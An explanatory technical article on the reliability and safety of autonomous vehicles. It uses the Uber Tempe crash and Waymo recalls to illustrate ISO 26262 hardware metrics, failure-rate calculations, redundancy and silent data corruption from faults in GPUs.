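# Reliability and explainability of safety-critical autonomous systems under operational stress

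## What does it mean for an autonomous system to be reliable?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions without a person at the controls. Driverless taxis are a well-known example. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) also lists uses in space exploration, nuclear decommissioning and household robotics. Engineers call such a system safety-critical if its incorrect behaviour could injure or kill someone.

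Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated time under stated conditions. A computer that runs for years in an air-conditioned room may fail much sooner behind a windscreen in a desert summer, so a reliability figure means little without the conditions. Operational stress means conditions that push a system towards its limits, such as heat, radiation, bad weather, overload, lost connections or attack. To cope with them, a system needs hardware that keeps working, usable estimates of its own uncertainty, software that attackers cannot easily subvert, and a way for people to find out why it acted as it did.

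Much of the difficulty in applying this definition to autonomous systems comes from the words "intended function". An engineer can state a pump's function in one line, but nobody has fully specified what a self-driving car should do in a city.

### From sensor to brake

A driverless car repeats the same chain of computations as it moves. Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, divide the chain into processing of raw sensor data, perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a person steps into the road ahead.

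Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser light) supply the raw data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes faults that can occur at this stage, such as a light detector losing sensitivity or dirt building up on a radar's cover. Perception software then detects and labels objects. It usually relies on a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer, and it may miss a person or mislabel them. Localisation software works out where the car is from satellite signals, motion sensors and a stored map. A counterfeit GPS signal or a falsified map can make it miscalculate the car's position.

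Prediction estimates where the person will go next, and a wrong estimate can place her outside the car's path when she is about to enter it. Planning selects a path and a speed, and can go wrong by ranking a less important goal above a more important one. Control turns the plan into brake pressure, which a false command on the car's internal network could override. Delays at any step are harmful because a car at 45 mph covers 20 metres each second. Ranjbar and colleagues point out that errors and delays spread through this loop and can degrade the driving even when each component looks correct on its own.

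The chain failed in just this way in 2018, when a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the car's computations in its *Vehicle Automation Report*. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the label based on lidar data switched several times between "other" and "vehicle", then became "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her past positions and so treated her as stationary. Whenever a label stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, as traffic would. It did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

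By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had detected an imminent collision, but it did not brake hard. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had added a one-second pause before any emergency braking. They had also ruled out maximum braking when it could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The human operator was responsible for braking hard in those cases, but according to the NTSB's final report, she was looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone.

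The system first detected the woman when she was roughly 110 metres ahead, and the car could have stopped in a little over 40 metres within the software's own braking limits. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

Engineers describe such a sequence with three terms. A fault is a defect or disturbance, an error is the wrong internal state it causes, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that results. In Tempe, the rule that discarded the woman's track was a fault, the predicted path was an error, and the missing braking was a failure. Many faults never cause a failure. For example, a stray particle may corrupt one distance measurement, but the next measurement may overwrite it before the car acts. Some standards use the terms in a different order, where a human error causes a fault in the software.

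The crash also happened within the operational design domain that Uber had set for its tests, meaning the places, speeds, weather and traffic in which it intended the system to operate. This domain included night driving and speeds up to 45 mph, and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. The software enforced only the map limits, and the operator was responsible for following the weather limits.

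A company can also shrink the domain when it finds a weakness. In 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, found that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. According to the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy while it worked on a permanent fix.

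### Why reliability and safety come apart

A system can be reliable but unsafe. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal on Chinese-language engineering terms, defines safety as whether a system avoids intolerable harm to people, property, the environment or the mission, under its intended use and foreseeable misuse.

In August 2025, for example, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting the behaviour of other road users. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, describes how this method interacted with an existing feature that kept the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A car would stop for a school bus, calculate that it might be in the way, and drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The sensors worked, and no component had broken. All 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect,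 so the same circumstances could cause the same wrong behaviour in any of them. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

Engineers measure reliability against a specification, so whether a car that passes a school bus is failing to perform its intended function, and is therefore also unreliable, depends on what they specified. In this case, a feature designed to keep the car out of a bus's way seemed sensible but helped create the danger. NHTSA (2026) opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo had completed a software update to fix the problem.

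When vehicles share software, such a mistake can affect all of them. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after its cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

A cautious system can still fail to do its job, as Waymo's did in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation first, a check the company introduced "out of an abundance of caution". Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and that requests for confirmation piled up faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited, traffic backed up behind them, and Waymo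 suspended the service.

It is less clear whether all that waiting was safe. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) relays local reports of cars blocking intersections. According to Gioino (2026), over a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze at once in Wuhan on March 31, 2026, some on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours. The police reported no injuries, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) mentions videos of stalled cars that other vehicles had rear-ended. Stopping lowers the risk only where other drivers expect it or can avoid the stopped car.

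The same dependence on circumstances explains why reliable components do not necessarily make a safe system. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) gave a simulated car the same small probability of a perception failure, such as one in a thousand, in different driving situations. At high speed, the failures reduced safety more on open road than at intersections, while at low speed they reduced it more at intersections. A single failure rate for the perception system would not show this difference.

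Ranjbar and colleagues report something similar from a simulated racing car whose neural networks shared one graphics processor. They found that the components should not all be made equally accurate. Giving the larger networks to the estimates that mattered most for safety, such as the car's sideways position, kept the car closer to its intended path than a poor allocation with more total computing power did.

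### Where the trouble comes from

Engineers sort the causes of dangerous behaviour into four groups, because each needs a different remedy.

Random hardware faults come from physical wear or disturbance. Nobody can predict when a particular chip will fail, but manufacturers can measure how often chips of that type fail.

Design errors are present in every copy of a product from the start. A typical example is two processes changing the same piece of memory at the wrong moment. Such an error appears whenever the triggering conditions recur, and only a design change removes it. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers both random hardware faults and design errors.

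Insufficient performance means that the hardware is sound and the software runs as built, but the result is still not good enough, as when a detector misses a pedestrian in heavy rain. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". A component's official safety grade does not rule the problem out. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a perception module that would be non-critical under ISO 26262 but could still create a hazard by failing to identify an object.

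Autonomous systems can also face attackers who deliberately look for weak points. Altered road signs can mislead a vehicle's perception system, and researchers remotely controlled critical functions in an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee.

A real incident can involve more than one of these types of failure. A cracked lens (hardware) can let in moisture that fogs the image (performance). In the Tempe crash, the unstable labels were a performance failure, while the rule that erased the woman's track each time her label changed was a design error that made the poor labelling far more dangerous.

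Radar and cameras have always had limits, but insufficient performance is harder to define for learned components. For conventional software, an engineer can write a requirement, such as a maximum delay between a command and the brakes, and check the program against it. No one can write an equivalent requirement for recognising a pedestrian that specifies every posture, garment, angle and kind of weather in pixels, so engineers use training examples instead. When the detector misses someone in the rain, there may be no faulty line of code and no written requirement that covers the case. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) observes that both ISO standards nonetheless assume exhaustive, well-defined requirements.

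### What failure rates can still do

Hardware engineers have good methods for estimating risk. They use failure modes and effects analysis to list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. They use fault trees to work back from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could cause it, assigning a probability to each. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that these methods do not carry over to learned models.

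Khlaaf argues that the methods depend on engineers knowing what each part should do and having measured how often it fails at random. Software failures are not random, because they follow from the design, so conventional software engineering relies on rigorous development, code analysis and thorough testing instead of measured failure rates. These practices are less effective for learned models. A model's design, she writes, "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn", so inspecting the design reveals much less about behaviour. Analysing each part separately also misses dangers that arise from how parts interact, as happened with the school buses.

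Hardware methods therefore still serve their original purpose, finding defects in components, as part of a wider assessment of the whole system. This is still a large task because a learned model runs on chips that fail at random and takes its input from sensors that age.

Khlaaf's conclusion may be too strong for fault trees. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) builds one for an emergency braking system with a learned sign detector, and treats the detector's malfunction as insufficient performance, separate from random hardware failure. The tree's logic still works, but the detector's failure probability means something different from a hardware component's. A chip's failure rate shifts with temperature in ways that engineers have measured, whereas a detector's miss rate depends on the scenes it processes, and it may miss the same person in one image after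 another. The example also assumes a working camera, uncorrupted data and no other signs that the detector could confuse with the right one. This probability is useful within a well-described operational design domain but unreliable outside it.

No single rate covers all four sources of trouble, so developers increasingly present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026, and those rules are based on this approach.

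### What explanations add

An explanation is useful for what people can do with it, beginning with the engineers who build the system. In October 2025 Waymo's staff investigated a rise in the number of school buses its cars were passing, traced it to the calculation about obstructing the buses, and changed the software. With only a count of violations, they would have known that something was wrong but not what to change.

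Supervisors need quick explanations while the system is running. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The answer was wrong even though the question specified exactly what information the software needed. Other fields also need such explanations. Farrell and colleagues describe a prototype for hospital emergency departments that suggests diagnoses by applying rules clinicians specified, so staff can examine how it reached a suggestion before they make the final judgement.

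Investigators examine the system last, often after someone has been hurt. Because the Uber car had logged its labels and predictions, the NTSB could tell that it had detected the woman early and predicted her path wrongly. A record of speed and braking would have shown only that the car failed to slow down. But the published timeline does not show why the labels kept changing. Such reasons can be hard to recover from learned software, and Ranjbar and colleagues count this opacity among the obstacles to using machine learning in safety-critical vehicles.

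## How is hardware reliability specified and calculated?

To turn measured hardware failure rates into a forecast, engineers start with the reliability function, R(t), which is the probability that a part is still working after t hours. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, defines the failure rate as the rate at which the surviving parts are failing at a given moment. If that rate stays at a constant value λ, then

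R(t) = exp(−λt)

A part with a failure rate (λ) of one in a million per hour has a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 hours. Its mean life is 1/λ, which is a million hours, or 114 years. This means that about one part fails each hour among a million in use, as long as the rate stays constant, not that any one part should be expected to last 114 years.

A constant failure rate implies that parts do not age, so a five-year-old chip is as likely to survive the next hour as a new one. According to NIST, however, engineers who plotted failure rates for many kinds of components kept finding a bathtub-shaped curve. The rate starts high and falls over several weeks to a few months as units with manufacturing defects fail. It then stays roughly level for most of the useful life, the only period when the simple formula holds, and finally climbs as materials wear out.

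The Weibull distribution covers all three periods by adding a shape parameter m and a characteristic life η:

R(t) = exp[−(t/η)^m]

The failure rate falls over time if m is below 1 and rises if m is above 1. If m is exactly 1, the failure rate is constant and the formula reduces to the simple one. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025), a study of connected vehicles, joins separate Weibull curves for the different periods.

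The choice of curve can greatly change how many failures are predicted. NIST gives the example of a car fuel pump with m = 1.5 and η = 8,000 hours, used for 800 hours a year. About 30% of these pumps fail within five years. An engineer who measured failures in the first year and assumed a constant rate would have predicted about 15%.

### FIT and mission profiles

Failure rates for electronics are so low that engineers measure them in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion device-hours. A rate of 10 FIT is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. A fleet of 5,000 robotaxis, each running 5,000 hours a year, would accumulate 25 million hours annually, so a 10-FIT part would fail somewhere in the fleet about once every four years.

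A car has many such parts. When a system needs all of its parts and they fail independently, its reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities, so constant failure rates add up. With 200 parts at 10 FIT each, the same fleet would have a failure about once a week.

Engineers state the conditions behind these rates in a mission profile, which lists the hours a part will spend at each temperature, vibration level and electrical load. Under the hardware part of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018), engineers setting criteria for checking a design should specify conditions including the mission profile, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference.

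A short time at high temperature can account for much of a chip's failure rate. Suppose a chip has a rate of 10 FIT at 55 °C. *Details of Reliability Calculations*, a note from the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, treats such parts as ageing about eight times faster at 85 °C. If the chip spends a tenth of its hours at 85 °C and the rest at 55 °C, its average rate is 17 FIT, and nearly half of its failures occur at 85 °C.

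Total operating hours matter too. The imaginary robotaxi runs for 5,000 hours in a year, which would take a private car driven for an hour a day almost 14 years. Parts that would outlast a private car may wear out in a robotaxi within a few years.

### How heat speeds up a test

A manufacturer that ran 1,000 chips of the 10-FIT kind at normal temperature would wait 11 years, on average, for one failure. Manufacturers therefore run chips hot. Many of the processes that degrade a chip speed up with temperature according to the Arrhenius equation, which comes from chemistry. The acceleration factor is

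A = exp[(Eₐ/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Here T₁ is the temperature in use and T₂ the temperature in the test, both in kelvin. Boltzmann's constant, k, is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. The activation energy, Eₐ, measures how strongly the process responds to heat.

For an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a use temperature of 55 °C (328.15 K) and a test temperature of 125 °C (398.15 K), Eₐ/k is about 8,120 K and the difference between the inverse temperatures is 0.000536 per kelvin. Their product is 4.35, so the acceleration factor is e^4.35, or about 78. Analog Devices lists 77 for the same conditions. A 1,000-hour test is therefore equivalent to about 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years.

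To get a failure rate, the company divides a chi-squared value, which depends on the number of failures and the chosen confidence level, by twice the equivalent device-hours. If 1,000 chips pass the 1,000-hour test without a failure, the estimate at 60% confidence is about 12 FIT. If only 100 chips are tested and all pass, the estimate is nearly 120 FIT. The chips may be equally good, but the smaller test provides less evidence, and Analog Devices warns that small samples make the rates artificially high. At 90% confidence, the larger test's estimate rises to about 30 FIT. NIST calls the underlying problem a paradox because the more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the failures needed to prove its reliability.

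The activation energy matters even more. If the true value were 0.5 eV, the acceleration factor would be about 22, and the test would represent only two and a half years of use. At 1.0 eV, the factor would be about 500. A manufacturer that uses 0.7 eV for everything is applying one average value to processes that may respond to heat quite differently.

The method also works only if heat produces the same failure mechanisms as normal use, but sooner, which is how NASA describes the aim of accelerated testing. An oven at constant temperature does not reproduce the repeated warming and cooling that cracks solder joints, the vibration that loosens connectors or the moisture that corrodes contacts, so these need separate tests. The Arrhenius factor also cannot predict radiation-induced errors or a design mistake present in every chip. A test that is too hot can cause damage that would never occur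 on the road.

### How dangerous would a failure be?

How low a failure rate needs to be depends on what the failure could do. ISO 26262 uses a grade called an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. Engineers consider each hazard, such as a car drifting out of its lane, in different driving situations and score three things:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
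- Exposure runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very often), and measures how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. It does not measure how often the malfunction happens.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) describes a shortcut for reading the standard's table, which is to add the hazard's three scores. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the sum is lower, or any score is zero, the hazard needs only ordinary quality management.

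Removing the driver raises the grades. Suppose drifting out of the lane could kill someone (S3) in a very common situation (E4). If an attentive driver could easily correct it (C1), the sum is 8 and the grade is ASIL B. In *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for NHTSA, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) found no clear guidance in the standard on controllability for highly automated vehicles. They assumed C3, because such a vehicle may have no steering wheel or pedals. With the same steering hardware, the drift then scores 10 and becomes ASIL D.

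### What ISO 26262 requires of hardware

Once a hazard has a grade, ISO 26262 applies three numerical tests to the hardware.

The single-point fault metric measures how well the design protects against individual faults. A single-point fault leads directly to danger because no safety mechanism covers it, while a residual fault slips past a mechanism that should have caught it. *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on software for building safety cases, gives the formula as

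1 − (rate of single-point and residual faults) / (rate of all faults)

where both rates cover only safety-related hardware.

The latent fault metric is the share of the remaining faults that are not latent. A latent fault does no harm on its own but stays hidden, like a dead backup processor that nobody notices until the main one fails.

The third test sets a target for the rate at which random hardware failures cause dangerous behaviour. Engineers call this rate the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures. Infineon's *AURIX™ MCU*, a chip manufacturer's technical note, lists the 2018 edition's targets:

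| | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Dangerous failures per hour | below 10⁻⁷ (100 FIT) | below 10⁻⁷ (100 FIT) | below 10⁻⁸ (10 FIT) |

ISO requires hardware developers to take these targets into account for ASIL C and D, but only recommends it for ASIL B. It sets no targets for ASIL A. Instead of calculating the overall rate, developers may examine each possible cause of danger separately.

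A design can meet the required single-point metric but exceed the target failure rate, or the reverse. A computer with a total fault rate of 2,000 FIT, of which 15 FIT is dangerous and uncovered, has a single-point metric of 99.25%. That is high enough for ASIL D, but 15 FIT exceeds the target of 10 FIT. A simple circuit with a total of 5 FIT and no protection meets the target rate, but if every fault is dangerous, its single-point metric is zero. Developers therefore have to add protection to meet the percentage requirements, even when the parts are very reliable.

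Published versions of the ISO 26262 targets differ. Ranjbar and colleagues' table gives the standard's limits as 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D, 10⁻⁷ for C, 10⁻⁶ for B and 10⁻⁵ for A. The figures for D and C match the standard, but the figure for B is ten times too lenient, and the standard has no target for A. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) correctly gives 10⁻⁷ for both B and C, but also gives 10⁻⁶ for A, in a table it describes as approximate.

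The mistake may have come from IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 descends. The same table gives that standard's safety integrity levels (SILs) as 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4, 10⁻⁷ for SIL 3, 10⁻⁶ for SIL 2 and 10⁻⁵ for SIL 1, the same four numbers that Ranjbar and colleagues assign to ASIL D down to A. The ISO 26262 targets could also change, since ISO (2026) opened a 12-week ballot on a draft revision of the standard's hardware part on October 14, 2026.

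Under IEC 61508, engineers use failures per hour for safety functions that run continuously or have to act more than once a year, and the probability of failure when called on for those needed less often (*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, 2025). This probability depends on how often engineers test the equipment. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a sensor that develops hidden faults at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and is tested every four years. A fault may go unnoticed for up to four years, or two years on average, so the chance that the sensor is not working at a random moment is about 0.09%. Testing it every eight years would double that chance.

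### Two channels are better than one, up to a point

A single computer is hard to keep below 10 FIT. Schildbach cites a controller with a stated rate of 3 FIT, which leaves only 7 FIT for the rest of an ASIL D function. He also notes that automated driving needs hardware several orders of magnitude more powerful than traditional car controllers. The usual solution is redundancy, which means that more than one channel can do the job.

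Suppose each of two channels fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the system must work for ten hours. Each channel has a probability of 10⁻⁵ of failing during the mission. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. Averaged over the ten hours, that is 10⁻¹¹ per hour, a thousandth of the ASIL D target.

Now suppose that 2% of each channel's failures are common-cause failures, in which a single event, such as a coolant leak or the loss of a shared power supply, disables both channels. These occur at 2% of 10⁻⁶, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is twice the ASIL D limit and 2,000 times the rate at which independent failures disable both. The channels would meet the limit only if common-cause failures made up less than 1% of each channel's failures.

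The shared portion is often assumed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) assesses redundant parts with a points checklist from a machinery standard, where 65 points is a pass, and then uses 10% as a conservative value for the shared portion. At 10%, the pair in the example would have a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Raising the shared portion from 2% to 10% multiplies the pair's failure rate by five, while halving each channel's failure rate only halves it.

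The calculation also assumes that both channels were working at the start. If nobody checks them for 10,000 hours, a failed channel can go unnoticed for months, and the average rate from independent failures alone rises to about 10⁻⁸ per hour. This is why the latent fault metric matters. When a safety concept for ASIL C or D sets no other interval, ISO lets engineers specify that the system will detect such faults within one power-up to power-down cycle. That cycle may be much longer for a robotaxi that stays on all day than for a private car.

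Redundant designs also differ in what happens after the first fault. In the simplest arrangement that Brewer and colleagues describe, two controllers do the same calculation and the system compares the results. If the results disagree, the system can't tell which controller is faulty, so it switches to a safe state. Since a fault in either controller triggers the switch, the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, twice the failure rate of a single controller. The imaginary robotaxi fleet would have about 50 such events a year. The 10⁻¹¹ figure assumes that the system keeps running on one controller after the other fails, which requires each controller to detect its own faults and shut itself down.

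With three controllers, the car keeps its steering when one fails because the two good ones outvote it. There are three possible pairs, so the rate at which any two fail independently is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. This is slightly worse than for two perfectly self-checking channels, but voting does not require a controller to diagnose itself. A third identical controller does not protect against a cause that disables all three, so if 2% of failures are shared, the rate is still about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

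Using different kinds of components helps with this problem. A car that finds its lane with both cameras and radar is less likely to lose both to the same manufacturing defect. If diversity cut the shared portion from 2% to 0.5%, the two-channel rate would drop to 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is within the ASIL D target. Diversity also makes the system more complex, since it must compare different kinds of data to work out whether a sensor is faulty. It is less dependable for software, where Schildbach cites evidence that independent teams writing the same program tend to make the same errors.

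### Can anyone trust the predicted rates?

Critics of these calculations object that predicted failure rates match field data poorly, and the arithmetic above strongly supports them. Changing the activation energy from 0.7 to 0.5 eV multiplies an estimated rate by three and a half. Testing 100 chips instead of 1,000 multiplies it by ten, even if none fail. The errors also differ in direction, since a small test makes good parts look worse than they are, while an overlooked cause of failure makes them look better.

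Schildbach regards the ISO 26262 targets as development goals and writes that finished systems far surpass them. If so, the targets are poor forecasts because they greatly underestimate the reliability of finished systems. He offers no field data for this claim. He also thinks the targets are not strict enough for the public to accept automated vehicles.

Defenders reply that the predictions can still rank designs, and often they can. If two circuits use the same kinds of chips in the same conditions, an error in the activation energy affects both equally and doesn't change their order. An engineer can also identify an unprotected part that contributes most of the danger, and fix it, without relying on the predicted total.

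But the ranking can reverse when the designs differ in an uncertain parameter, such as activation energy. Suppose one chip has a failure rate of 10 FIT at 55 °C and an activation energy of 0.7 eV, and another has 15 FIT and 0.3 eV. At 85 °C, the first reaches about 80 FIT and the second about 36, so a company that chose between them using a mild mission profile would pick the wrong chip for a hot climate.

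Redundancy raises the same difficulty, because the assumed share of failures with a common cause can determine which design looks better. Two identical channels that each fail at 10⁻⁶ per hour, with 2% of failures from shared causes, fail together from those causes at 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. For two diverse channels that fail twice as often but share only 0.5% of failures, the rate is lower, at 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the diverse channels really share 1.5%, their rate is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the identical pair is more reliable.

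Field records can replace some of these assumptions. Schildbach describes a route in ISO 26262 for components with a long service history. For ASIL D, it requires an observed incident rate below 1 FIT, which takes at least a billion hours of operation to demonstrate. A part fitted to a million private cars, each driven an hour a day, would accumulate these hours in under three years. The fleet of 5,000 robotaxis would need 40 years, and its operator would replace the hardware many times in that period.

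## What happens when a fault corrupts the computation?

A broken computer is easiest to handle when it stops, because the rest of the system can detect the missing output. A computer with a faulty chip may keep running and send out wrong numbers that look normal. The danger then depends on how wrong the numbers are, what the software does with them and whether anything checks them first.

### Bit flips and damaged circuits

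Chips store numbers as bits, each a 0 or a 1. A transient fault, such as a voltage fluctuation or a particle strike, can flip a bit without damaging the chip. The resulting error, called a soft error, disappears when the software overwrites the bit or someone restarts the device.

The particles are mostly neutrons, which form when radiation from space collides with molecules in the upper atmosphere. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes their effects in *In-flight upset* (2011), its report on an airliner accident. At 40,000 feet, about 5,600 high-energy neutrons pass through each square centimetre every hour, around 300 times as many as at ground level. Experiments in the 1990s, some aboard aircraft, found that about half a megabyte of memory had between one upset per 10,000 flight hours and one per 100 flight hours.

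Cars are exposed to far fewer neutrons but have far more memory. If the upset rate is proportional to neutron exposure, the lowest of those measured rates would still be about 330 FIT on the ground for half a megabyte, far above the ASIL D target of 10 FIT. Most flips are harmless, and newer memory cells differ in sensitivity, so this figure doesn't scale directly to a driving computer with gigabytes of memory. It does show why designers rarely leave large memories unprotected.

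A permanent fault comes from wear or a manufacturing defect. For example, a connection inside the chip might stay at 0 whatever value the circuit sends through it. Restarting the chip does not fix the fault, and the error returns whenever a calculation depends on that connection.

Both kinds of fault can have the same four outcomes, which *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes from the Open Compute Project, an industry group. A fault is masked if it leaves the output unchanged, and corrected if the hardware finds and repairs the damage. If the hardware finds the damage but can't repair it, the program usually stops or reports an error. The fourth outcome is silent data corruption, in which the program delivers a wrong result and no hardware check reports it.

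### Why it matters which bit flips

Suppose a car's software stores the distance to a pedestrian, 20 metres, as a 32-bit floating-point number. This format resembles scientific notation, but in base 2, so the software stores 20 as 1.25 × 2⁴. One bit records the sign, eight record the exponent and 23 record the fraction. A single flip can have very different effects:

| Bit that flips | Distance after the flip |
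|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 20.000002 m |
| Highest fraction bit | 28 m |
| Lowest exponent bit | 10 m |
| Third-lowest exponent bit | 320 m |
| Highest exponent bit | practically 0 m |
| Sign bit | −20 m |

The smallest of these errors has no effect on the driving. If the erroneous distance is 28 metres, the car might brake too late, and if it is 320 metres, the car might not brake at all. Only the negative distance is obviously impossible.

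A neural network can reach the same answer despite many such errors. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights and adds up the results. Many networks replace negative values with zero between layers, so if a flip turns −3 into −6, the next layer receives zero either way. When a network chooses between labels, it picks the one with the highest score. If "pedestrian" scores 2.1 and "background" scores 1.4, an error that lowers 2.1 to 2.09 doesn't change the choice.

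But if the highest exponent bit of that 2.1 flips, the score drops to practically zero and the network reports background where a person is standing. A flip in a weight can do more damage, because the network reuses its weights for every image. If the highest exponent bit of a 0.5 weight flips, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, enough to outweigh every other number in the sum. The weight stays wrong until the software reloads it or the memory hardware repairs it.

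### What silent corruption looks like

In May 2026, Tung and colleagues, a team led by the chip designer NVIDIA, published a study of how permanent faults affect a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large neural networks. They used fault injection, which means introducing faults deliberately. They simulated a data-centre GPU at the level of individual logic gates, but included only two of its processing blocks. In each run, they forced one connection to stay at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small test programs, and compared the contents of memory with those from a fault-free run. The programs did basic arithmetic, such as adding numbers or multiplying matrices. Together, the runs took more than three million simulator hours.

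About 25,000 faults caused silent corruption, and about 28,000 caused the program to hang or the hardware to detect an error. Nearly half of the faults that had any visible effect therefore went unreported.

The silent cases contained about 600 million wrong values. Of these, 50.68% were zeros and 48.31% were ordinary nonzero numbers. Only 1.01% were infinity or NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero.

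NaN and infinity are rare because the format represents them only with exponent bits that are all 1. Five particular bits would have to flip together to turn the 20-metre distance into either one. Zeros are common because a fault in the control circuits can prevent a calculation from running, leaving the zeros that were in memory at the start. A running vehicle reuses its memory, so a skipped calculation might instead leave the result from an earlier image, which could be harder to spot than a zero.

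Programs often screen for NaN and infinity because the test takes little compute and the values are plainly wrong, but this check would miss about 99% of the wrong values in this study. It could catch a larger share of incidents, since the average silent case contained some 24,000 wrong values and a single NaN among them would raise an alarm. Its success would depend on where the fault was, because faults in the matrix-multiplication units were more likely to produce NaN or infinity. Screening for zeros is harder because healthy networks produce many of them.

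The study also casts doubt on the common practice of testing software by flipping one random bit. Single-bit flips made up at most 40% of the corruptions in which bits flipped and left an ordinary number, compared with 72–98% in earlier observations of conventional processors. The wrong values also tended to recur at regular intervals in memory, such as every eighth or sixteenth position, because a GPU processes data in groups. Faults in the control circuits often corrupted between 20% and 75% of a processing block's output. A network that tolerates one wrong value may fail when there are thousands in a regular pattern, so a one-bit test can overstate its robustness.

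One finding is more reassuring. The exponent bits, where a flip can do the most harm, flipped least often.

The results apply to permanent faults. One-bit tests are still easier to justify for particle strikes on memory. According to the ATSB's report, about 1% of strike effects change more than one bit, although denser chips can be more prone to these multi-bit effects. A vehicle chip has its own circuit layout and protection, so its proportions could differ from those of a data-centre GPU. The rarity of NaN should carry over better, because it depends largely on the number format.

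### From a wrong number to a wrong decision

Finding out how often corruption would change a driving decision requires studying a full network, not just basic arithmetic. Simulating the network gate by gate would take far too long, so researchers inject faults at a higher level. They can alter the network's weights directly, which is fast but ignores how the chip works, or flip bits in the instructions a real GPU is executing.

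Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the instruction-level approach with six language models in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*. They ran each model 4,000 times with between one and eight random faults, and abnormal outcomes became more common as the number of faults increased. They caution that findings from older image-recognition networks may not hold for transformers, the design behind language models and many newer vision systems. They also cite work that found certain layers of vision transformers particularly sensitive to single flips. If the same is true of a car's perception network, engineers could concentrate protection on its most sensitive layers.

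Results from language models are a poor guide to how often driving software would fail, partly because of how researchers count errors. Chai and colleagues count any change in the generated text as silent corruption. An equally strict count for a car would treat a one-millimetre shift in a pedestrian's detected position the same as a failure to detect the pedestrian. A useful driving test must run the corrupted result through planning and control and check whether the car still brakes.

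### What protection costs and misses

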